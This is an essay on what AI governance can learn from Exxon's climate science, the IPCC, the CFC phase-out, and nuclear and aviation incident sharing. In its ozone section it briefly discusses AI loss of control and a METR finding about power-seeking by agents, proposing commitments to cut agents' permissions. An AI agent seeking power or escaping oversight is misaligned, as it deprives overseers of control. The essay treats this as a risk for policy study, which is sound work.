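Exxon's scientists projected global warming about as accurately as other scientists did. They estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced its finding of human influence on the climate in 1995. Yet in 2000, a year after Exxon merged with Mobil, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists didn't understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

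Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares, and their funders include the Rockefeller Family Fund. But others can check their main results, which come from comparing published graphs with temperature records. Accurate projections don't establish what Exxon's executives believed, although a 1982 briefing with one of the better forecasts circulated widely among managers. Some of the science was also public, since five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers.

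Exxon's scientists contributed to the shared understanding of warming while its executives disputed that understanding in speeches and press releases. A company's public doubts are therefore poor evidence of what its experts think. If the company would call the science uncertain whatever its experts had found, its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about their findings.

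AI developers are inconsistent in a different way, since several of their leaders publicly warn of catastrophe while their companies build more capable models. Their private evidence about a particular product could still differ from what they say about it. Investigative journalists made Exxon's memos from the late 1970s public in 2015. AI regulators can't wait that long to learn what a company's own tests found, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to disclose such results early.

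### Whether consensus hides the worst outcomes

Other critics accuse the IPCC of being too cautious. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argue that its search for agreement draws attention to expected outcomes, so that policymakers fix on the numbers in its summaries and lose sight of more extreme possibilities.

Oppenheimer and colleagues' main example is sea level. The fourth assessment, in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster, because the models of the time couldn't represent that process well. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. In the passages that Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints, Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that the range's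 upper limit was lower than the previous assessment's, although new observations had made the ice sheets look less predictable.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later used interviews and IPCC documents to trace how this happened. According to their abstract, which Curry (2012) reprints in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, scientists' consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet broke down between the third and fourth assessments, and the IPCC decided not to give a prediction for it in the fourth. Policymakers thus got less information about a hazard as scientists became less sure of it, because the process was built to report agreement.

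IPCC authors Solomon, Alley and colleagues rejected the criticism in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They called several of the critics' statements misleading and pointed out that the summary did mention the ice sheets in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that a written caveat doesn't make up for a number in a prominent table. Their argument seems stronger, because an engineer planning a sea wall will probably take the number from the table.

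Later assessments gave the critics some support. By 2010, several national and international assessments had concluded that sea-level rise could exceed one metre by 2100, according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010). In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range and warned separately that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions. This shows that a consensus body can report extreme outcomes, though the IPCC took 14 years to do so.

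Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, suggest a more general cause. They argue that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they demand more evidence for dramatic claims, and so tend to underestimate change. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Attacks like the one on Santer would give cautious scientists another reason to hold back.

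The temperature forecasts fit less well with the idea that scientists err toward caution. In the study of Exxon, the projections missed in both directions, and after the adjustment for greenhouse gases, the three sets that failed had all predicted too much warming. If scientists do err toward caution, it may be mainly about processes they understand poorly, such as the collapse of ice sheets or loss of control over AI.

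A single consensus figure can hide large disagreements among experts. Suppose that eight experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1% and two put it at 20%. The median estimate is 0.1%, but the mean is about 4.1%. A company that delays a model when the risk exceeds 2% would go ahead if it used the median and delay if it used the mean. Which figure the company should use is debatable, but it can't consider the question unless the assessment includes the full spread of estimates.

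### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

The idea of an IPCC for AI is several years old, and the UN's scientific panel on AI draws on the climate panel's design. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The participants liked the idea of a central body that would compare independently built risk models and present an overall view. They also warned that governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on the IPCC. An AI counterpart would face similar pressure, because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

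Climate science has four advantages that would be hard to reproduce in AI. The first is a physical theory. Exxon's scientists used fairly simple models of the heat that enters and leaves the Earth, and those models predicted warming accurately decades ahead. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how an AI model with a new kind of training will behave.

Climate data are also public. Supran and colleagues could use five separate temperature records that no oil company could withhold. AI developers hold the most important results privately, so an AI panel could do everything the IPCC does and still miss them.

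Climate scientists also had time. The IPCC began work in 1988, announced the "discernible" influence seven years later and has kept refining its estimates since. Frontier models change within months. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted to update risk models whenever the evidence changes substantially, for instance when a company releases a much more capable model, not only on fixed dates. But even frequent updates don't provide outcomes to check the estimates against, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the assessments are meant to prevent them.

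The last advantage of the climate assessments is their independence from the oil companies. The IPCC could fill its author teams from universities and government laboratories because scientists there knew as much about warming as Exxon did. Outside researchers know far less about unreleased AI models than frontier developers do.

Other IPCC practices would transfer more easily. Climate scientists routinely compare many models built on different assumptions, and Jackson and colleagues recommend the same for AI. When two models disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. Two models may also give very different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Companies that can't agree on how likely a disaster is might then agree on which safeguard to adopt first.

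Bommasani would begin with narrower questions. He argues that existing bodies such as the International AI Safety Report summarise evidence, but that none is responsible for forming a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, do this by setting up a standing working group, holding debates, and surveying researchers before and after each conference. His suggested topics include which tests of AI models deserve trust and which thresholds a law should use. Evidence can help to answer these questions, and the surveys would show whether opinions had changed. He acknowledges that the IPCC's focus on consensus may lead it to understate extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

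One objection is that the AI industry funds much of NeurIPS and is represented in its leadership. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this. The oil companies' history partly supports him, since Exxon's scientists did honest and accurate work. But most of the damage came from executives, lobbyists and public relations firms, and rules about authorship would not have applied to them. Such rules also wouldn't stop AI developers from sharing their test results selectively.

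An AI assessment could address both problems by adopting the IPCC's rule on comments. The organisers could ask each developer to review the draft in the company's name, say which findings its unpublished tests support or contradict, and agree to have its comments published with the authors' replies. Some companies would refuse, and others would submit bland comments written by their lawyers. But a developer that accepted a finding in review and later disputed it before a legislature would have to explain what had changed.

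## Ozone assessments and the makers of CFCs

Before the IPCC existed, chemical companies faced shared assessments of one of their own products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the largest of these companies gave CFCs up. CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that were used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. They don't burn and are barely toxic. They also react with almost nothing, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Radiation there splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

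Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, made this argument in *Nature* in 1974. They based it on laboratory chemistry and calculation because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

### Joint research and a public promise

CFC producers had started looking into their product's effects two years earlier. In 1972 DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, invited its competitors to discuss what happened to the gases after they escaped. Nineteen companies then formed a joint panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a figure of $3–5 million,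 perhaps because it counts only the early years.

The research did not show that CFCs were harmless. DuPont acknowledged in 1986 that 12 years of work by industry, governments and universities had settled several parts of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but it still considered the long-term effects very uncertain. The producers also built a reliable system for reporting how much CFC they made. This system became important later, when DuPont's scientists learned from it that production was growing again.

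Manufacturers fought the theory in public. They bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, it promised that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The quotation comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile paper by Greenpeace, which also reports that a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman two weeks later calling the theory "utter nonsense". If both quotations are accurate, DuPont had promised to act on a hazard that its chairman did not believe existed.

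Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss then varied widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 7%, with a range of 2% to 20%, according to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* in Resources. An academy report a few years later predicted 16%, and by 1983 the estimate had fallen to 2–4%. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), but it stopped the work in the early 1980s. The candidates were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Stopping was consistent with the promise, but it meant that substitutes were still about five years away when the estimates of ozone loss rose again.

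### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

International assessments of the ozone layer began in 1981, according to a chronology by NOAA, the American atmospheric agency. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked for more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the most ambitious of the early assessments. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, considers this accepted body of data a precondition for the treaty that followed.

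In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. None of the models in use had predicted this. Satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. For the next two years, scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

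In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, combined the industry's production data with models much like those in the 1985 assessment. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September, DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on emissions. The company had previously treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. It still saw no immediate hazard, but it now argued that limiting emissions was prudent because scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. BP's chief executive took a similar position on climate change 11 years later.

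On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Benedick stresses that they signed before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, or had established any ozone loss over the latitudes where most people live.

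### March 1988

In February 1988, three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, by then its chairman, refused in a letter of 4 March, which the Greenpeace paper quotes. He reaffirmed the 1975 promise but said the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

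The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March. NASA had set up the panel in October 1986 with other American agencies and two UN bodies, and more than 100 scientists took part. They didn't just review published papers. They reanalysed nearly all the ground-based and satellite records, allowing for natural cycles. The Ozone Trends Panel's *Introduction* to its report gives these losses:

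| Where and when | Measured loss of ozone |
| --- | --- |
| 30–64° north, yearly average, 1969 to 1986 | 1.7–3.0% |
| 30–64° north, December to March, 1969 to 1986 | 2.3–6.2% |
| South of 60° south, throughout the year, since 1979 | 5% or more |
| Antarctica in spring, over the previous decade | More than 50% overall, and 95% in places at 15–20 km altitude |

For the northern winter, most models had predicted a loss of only 0.8–2.0%.

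Eighteen months earlier, DuPont had defended its position by citing measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. Much of the evidence against that claim was already in the old records, but finding it took a careful joint reanalysis. The panel also rejected the most alarming number in circulation, a satellite-based claim that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone each year, and traced the error to wrong assumptions about how part of the instrument had degraded. That rejection would make it hard for a sceptic to argue that the panel would have announced a disaster whatever the data showed.

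The panel included Rowland, who had helped raise the alarm, and McFarland, its only member from industry. DuPont's managers could therefore ask McFarland, their own employee, whether the reanalysis was sound. McFarland and Steed recommended that the company end nearly all CFC production, and on 24 March, nine days after the panel reported and 20 days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out. By August it aimed to eliminate the two most heavily used compounds by 2000, and two other American producers had said they would leave the business but gave no date (The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*).

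Benedick writes that the panel's findings implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but the panel was more cautious. The scientists held industrial chlorine primarily responsible for the Antarctic loss, but wrote that the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. DuPont therefore acted before every point was proven.

### Whether science or profit moved DuPont

The company's own explanation was that it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the decision was largely settled by 1986 and that the 1988 announcement only sped it up. They give commercial reasons:

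- The two main CFCs earned little. American limits on CFC spray cans in the 1970s had left producers with too many factories, and prices hadn't risen in real terms for more than a decade.
- DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few competitors able to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting the old one.
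- American regulators were talking about an immediate 85% cut. DuPont preferred a treaty that would also bind its European rivals, because the spray-can ban had cost American producers about 20% of the world market.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) instead credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with shaping the timing and strictness of the rules, most importantly by influencing the American government and DuPont. Benedick likewise calls science the indispensable element in the treaty's success.

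Profit is the better explanation of which companies moved first. European producers had the same 1985 assessment, but they still had their spray-can market and resisted controls. During the negotiations, Benedick's team came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Profit is a worse explanation of the timing, because the panel's report came out between 4 and 24 March, while the economics of substitutes didn't change. DuPont's main candidate still faced at least five years of safety tests, and another promising compound had just turned out to be highly toxic to animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

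That still leaves two ways the report could have worked. It could have convinced DuPont's managers that CFCs were dangerous, or it could have convinced them that governments would soon ban CFCs. The second doesn't require them to believe anything about ozone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that substitutes would earn a producer $100 million a year under strict limits on CFCs and lose it $60 million a year without them. CFCs earn nothing under strict limits. Without limits, they earn an American producer $20 million and a European one $100 million. The expected yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

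| Chance of strict limits | Either producer switches | American keeps making CFCs | European keeps making CFCs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −12 | 14 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 70% | 52 | 6 | 30 |

At 30% neither company switches, at 50% only the American one does, and at 70% both do. The real companies changed position in roughly this order. An assessment that persuades governments can therefore change what companies do by changing the rules they expect, even if no executive revises their estimate of the hazard.

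So the two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the profit in substitutes depended on regulation, and the case for regulation depended on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this, writing that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. They seem right that a company with nothing else to sell would have been much harder to persuade with the same reports.

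DuPont's later conduct doesn't help show which explanation is right. In October 1991 it brought its deadline for phasing out CFCs forward to 1996, citing new findings by UN bodies that ozone was disappearing faster than expected (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)). By then it had invested heavily in substitutes and stood to gain from an earlier deadline.

### Engineers who judged what could be replaced

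In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, organised four standing panels to advise the treaty's members on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. UNEP (1989) summarised the panels' first reports for a review of whether the controls were strict enough. At the resulting meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

The technology panel was unusual because Tolba admitted experts from industry and the armed forces, mainly from organisations that had pledged to stop using the chemicals. Committees under the panel then examined particular uses of the chemicals. Stephen Andersen co-chaired the committee on solvents, so he and his colleagues aren't neutral, but they describe the work in useful detail.

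Halons are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. One co-chair of the halon committee was responsible for the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the committee that set American fire-protection standards for halon. Testing and training accounted for 90% of emissions, and the two men organised the research and demonstrations needed to end both uses. Electronics experts from the solvents committee documented that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. Andersen and colleagues say this work persuaded governments to end halon production in 1994, two years before that of any other ozone-depleting substance.

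These engineers came from companies that used the chemicals, which helped because users and producers had different interests. DuPont hoped electronics companies would wait for its new solvent. AT&T and others instead developed water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. A committee of producers alone might well have reported that solvent users had no alternative yet.

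Choosing members who had already pledged to stop using CFCs presumably made the panel more optimistic. But the claim that a factory can do without CFCs is easy to check, and some members could cite their own factories as evidence. A similar panel for AI might ask which jobs an agent can do without internet access, or how much a given monitoring system slows the work. Banks, hospitals and software companies that deploy agents would know a lot about this, and they have no reason to protect a developer's sales.

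In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 producers from around the world also founded two joint programmes, one to test the toxicity of possible substitutes and the other to study what the substitutes would do in the environment. Pooling the tests avoided duplication and let the companies choose scientists whom regulators respected. Falkner points out that this cooperation was mostly limited to testing, while the producers competed hard in the substitutes market. DuPont alone committed more than $45 million to finding alternatives in 1989. AI developers could plausibly do the same, sharing tests of a safeguard while competing on the product that contains it.

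Joint testing didn't stop the companies from choosing substitutes that caused new environmental problems. Industry and government officials wanted replacements quickly and largely ignored warnings that these might need regulation too. Hydrofluorocarbons, one family of substitutes, barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down. The Montreal Protocol has nonetheless ended about 99% of the world's production of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

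### Saying in advance what evidence would count

DuPont's 1975 promise may be the most useful part of this history for AI. The company doubted the hazard but still said publicly what would make it stop producing CFCs. Thirteen years later, Heckert had to address that promise when he answered the senators. When the evidence arrived, DuPont could present its reversal as keeping its word, which is much easier for a company than admitting it was wrong.

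The promise was also badly drafted. DuPont had never specified how large an ozone loss would count, who would judge the evidence or how quickly production would end, so Heckert could reaffirm the promise and refuse to act in the same letter. The National Academy of Sciences, a highly reputable source, estimated a 7% loss in 1976, but its estimate did not trigger the promise.

A better promise would have specified what to measure, how large a change would count, who would judge it and how soon DuPont would act. DuPont could have promised to stop within five years if an independent panel found that average ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by more than 1% after allowing for natural cycles. The Ozone Trends Panel's figure of 1.7–3.0% would have met that condition, and DuPont would have had no grounds for a letter like Heckert's.

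Even this version would have been triggered late. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before ozone suddenly collapsed, and some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for more than a century. If damage can arrive that abruptly and last that long, the trigger has to be an earlier sign, such as the concentration of chlorine. Loss of control over AI also calls for an earlier trigger, because a developer that waits for the harm itself may have no chance to keep its promise.

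Frontier developers already publish conditional promises that are more precise than DuPont's, such as OpenAI's rule about halting at its "Critical" threshold. But these mostly cover hazards that the company already takes seriously, and the company usually decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. No frontier developer appears to have openly doubted a hazard and stated what evidence would make it change course, as DuPont did. Meta perhaps comes closest, since it considers work on loss of control to be at an early stage, though that isn't the same as doubting the danger.

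METR wrote in its report on four companies that it knew of no egregious power-seeking by agents outside artificial scenarios. A developer that considers such behaviour an artefact of contrived tests could promise to cut its own agents' permissions within 30 days if METR, or another assessor it names, confirms one case during ordinary work at any company, and to keep them reduced until outsiders have checked its monitoring. Like a red line, such a promise would restrict the developer little if it is right about the hazard. If it can't think of any finding that would change its mind, its rivals and regulators should know that before they spend years collecting evidence to persuade it.

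## Shared accident analysis in nuclear power and aviation

Companies can argue for years about harm that hasn't happened yet. After an accident, nobody can doubt that the harm is possible, and rivals can work out together what caused it. They can sometimes start before an accident, if a precursor event (an earlier, less harmful event with the same fault) has revealed the problem.

Two American disasters of the 1970s had precursors that people noticed, understood and reported, but the operators who needed the warnings never received them. The nuclear and aviation industries then set up systems for companies to share what they learned. Both industries became much safer, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing.

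### A stuck valve in Ohio

Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it opens when the pressure gets too high.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse cut off the water supply to one steam generator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, recorded what followed in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977). The reactor could no longer shed its heat properly, so the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. As cooling water escaped and the pressure fell, the remaining water reached its boiling point within six minutes. Steam pushed water up into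 the pressurizer, so the gauge showed a full tank while the reactor was losing water. The operators trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, from 1979, allows a comparison:

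| | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor power | 9% | Near full power |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Misleading sign | Rising level in the pressurizer | Rising level, and a light that showed only that the valve had received a signal to close |
| Emergency cooling | Operators interfered with it | Operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 |
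| Time until operators stopped the leak | 20 to 25 minutes | Over two hours |
| Result | No serious consequences | Severe core damage, at a cost of $1 billion to $1.86 billion |

At least three people had seen the danger more than a year before the accident:

- A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, "perhaps probable", have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.
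- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to take the wrong action.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. The manufacturer, the NRC and an advisory committee on reactor safety all received the analysis.

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC also investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither told other utilities what their operators should do in a similar one. The Kemeny Commission concluded that both had disregarded the warnings. The harmless outcome at 9% power probably made the warnings easier to disregard, and the NRC was preoccupied with much larger leaks. No organisation was responsible for passing one plant's experience on to others. The omission mattered because the Three Mile Island core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left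 the emergency pumps alone.

### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, describes how the crew discussed the approach and reached 7,000 feet. The controller then cleared them for an approach to runway 12. They took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, 46 kilometres west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit.

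About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same descent on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident through United's new anonymous reporting programme. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), United warned its own pilots about the ambiguous chart, and the airline's report reached the FAA. TWA's pilots heard nothing, because the industry had no accepted way to spread such a warning quickly.

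The FAA could have spread the word that pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach", but its witnesses testified at the public hearing that they weren't aware of the problem. Investigators found that the evidence didn't support this testimony, because various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase for several years (US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reprints the passage). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, but it also faulted the FAA for ignoring users' long-standing concerns.

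United's programme had worked well for the airline itself, but TWA's crew would have received the same warning only if United had also shared it with its competitors.

### How one plant's fault became every plant's instructions

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. INPO's Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, known as SEE-IN, does what nobody had done after Davis-Besse:

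1. INPO collects reports of faults and mistakes from nuclear plants.
2. Its staff pick out the significant ones and ask whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.
3. If it could, INPO sends an analysis to the other operators.
4. Each plant works out whether the problem applies to its own equipment and, if so, changes its procedures, hardware or training.

American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, according to the NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982), so it made little sense for each utility to read them all. The letter also shows that after Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to have procedures for getting outside experience to its operators and into their training. The NRC endorsed INPO's SEE-IN program as a way to meet that requirement, which gave utilities a reason to use it, but each plant remained responsible for acting on what it learned.

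GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, describes two cases in which INPO warned the industry of a hazard before the NRC did. In June 1989, maintenance staff at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place while tracing an electrical fault. Two pumps lost power, and the utility had to shut the reactor down. INPO circulated a report on 27 September. NRC staff decided in December that the industry needed a warning, then found that INPO had already sent one. The following February, INPO warned of relief valves with badly adjusted nozzles. The NRC had been drafting a notice on the same problem, which had turned up at three plants. Staff at any one of them might have seen only a local maintenance error.

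INPO has no legal power over the utilities, so it relies on peers to get them to act on its findings. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual*. Around 2010, a team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the inspectors worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and then graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

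Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the industry, could also see the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. It required members to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave.

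The hardest test of peer pressure was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems from December 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil spill commission, this was when the industry learned how much influence INPO had. But it took more than three years for the executives to lose their jobs, and the regulator, not INPO, ordered the shutdown.

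### Hostages of each other

Utilities accepted this intrusion because an accident at one plant threatened them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO's early years, Rees attributes the industry's unity partly to a "mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". People in the industry recalled that each utility had been an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island.

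A small calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Assume that each of 26 utilities has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year. An accident costs its owner $2 billion and costs every other utility $400 million in new rules, closures and lost public support. One utility's expected yearly losses are then

- from its own plants: 0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million;
- from everyone else's: 25 × 0.1% × $400 million = $10 million.

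This utility would gain more from halving the risk at other companies' plants ($5 million a year) than from eliminating the risk at its own ($2 million), so it has good reason to share what it knows and to press careless members to improve. That incentive disappears if the utility would gain more from a rival's accident, by winning new customers, than it would lose in public trust. American utilities of the time mostly had regional monopolies, so they could win few customers from one another's accidents. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company's accident could help another if the public blames only the first.

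In 1985, American reactors had about 530 unplanned shutdowns. By 2007, the average number had fallen nearly tenfold and workers' radiation exposure had dropped to about a sixth, according to the NRC. Shutdowns are a reasonable measure of safety because, as *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains, most unplanned outages begin with a sudden halt that puts extreme stress on equipment.

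INPO isn't the only possible cause of the improvement. The NRC strengthened its own oversight after 1979 and attributes the improvement to this. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. The new owners earned money only when their reactors ran, so they had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in such research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The sales also began only in the late 1990s, so they can't explain earlier gains.

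Hausman could compare plants that changed owners with plants that didn't. Nobody can compare INPO members with non-members in the same way, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it. INPO probably helped, since operators learned from its reports about specific faults they would otherwise have had to discover themselves, but no one can reliably estimate how much.

### Reporting mistakes to NASA

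The crash of Flight 514 led to a reporting system that covered every airline. In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential programme through which pilots and others could report incidents without punishment. Pilots might be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it can suspend their licences, so in August it gave NASA the job of collecting and analysing the reports. The FAA paid for the programme and granted the immunity. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

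In its first twenty years, the system handled more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts, and NASA said it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Some alerts concerned hazards that could mislead pilots at a single airport, such as an ambiguous taxiway sign in Louisiana. The chart at Dulles was a hazard of the same kind.

The reports couldn't show how often something went wrong, because people chose whether to send them. Airline pilots filed 1,815 of the 2,568 reports received in March 1996. Cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and everyone else outside the cockpit or control tower together filed 33. A fault that only a mechanic would notice could therefore go unreported for a long time, and NASA was looking for ways to involve maintenance staff and flight attendants.

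### Ranking the remedies

An industry can't tell from individual reports what to fix first. William Bozin, who was safety director of the airlines' trade association, writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the association, Boeing and the pilots' union founded a joint team in January 1997 to coordinate their safety work. That year, two national commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007. The FAA responded in April 1998 with Safer Skies, an initiative in which experts from government and industry formed three steering committees, according to the GAO. The committee for airlines is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

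Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) study past accidents together, sort them by type and look for the remedies that would save the most lives. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, including aircraft that lost control in flight, flew into the ground or hit birds. It measures them in "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The 65 accidents add up to 13.9 planeloads because most of them had survivors. A simple count would give those accidents the same weight as a crash that killed everyone on board.

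The benefit of a remedy can then be estimated roughly as

share of fatality risk removed = share of risk from that type of accident × share of those accidents the remedy would prevent × share of the fleet that adopts it

For example, if a whole fleet adopted a warning device that prevents 80% of a type of accident responsible for 30% of the risk, the device would remove 24% of the risk. New fleet-wide training that prevents half of a type responsible for 10% would remove 5%. An airline and a union could disagree widely about either figure and still agree to start with the device. They also don't need to agree on how dangerous flying is overall, because the ranking depends only on the share of the risk each measure removes.

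Airlines adopt CAST's remedies voluntarily. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, however, inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

### How much of the 83% belongs to CAST

The FAA reports that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, slightly more than the target. But the original goal of Safer Skies was 80% fewer fatal accidents per flight hour. Fatality risk also depends on how many of the people on board die, so it can fall by 80% without the fatal accident rate falling as much.

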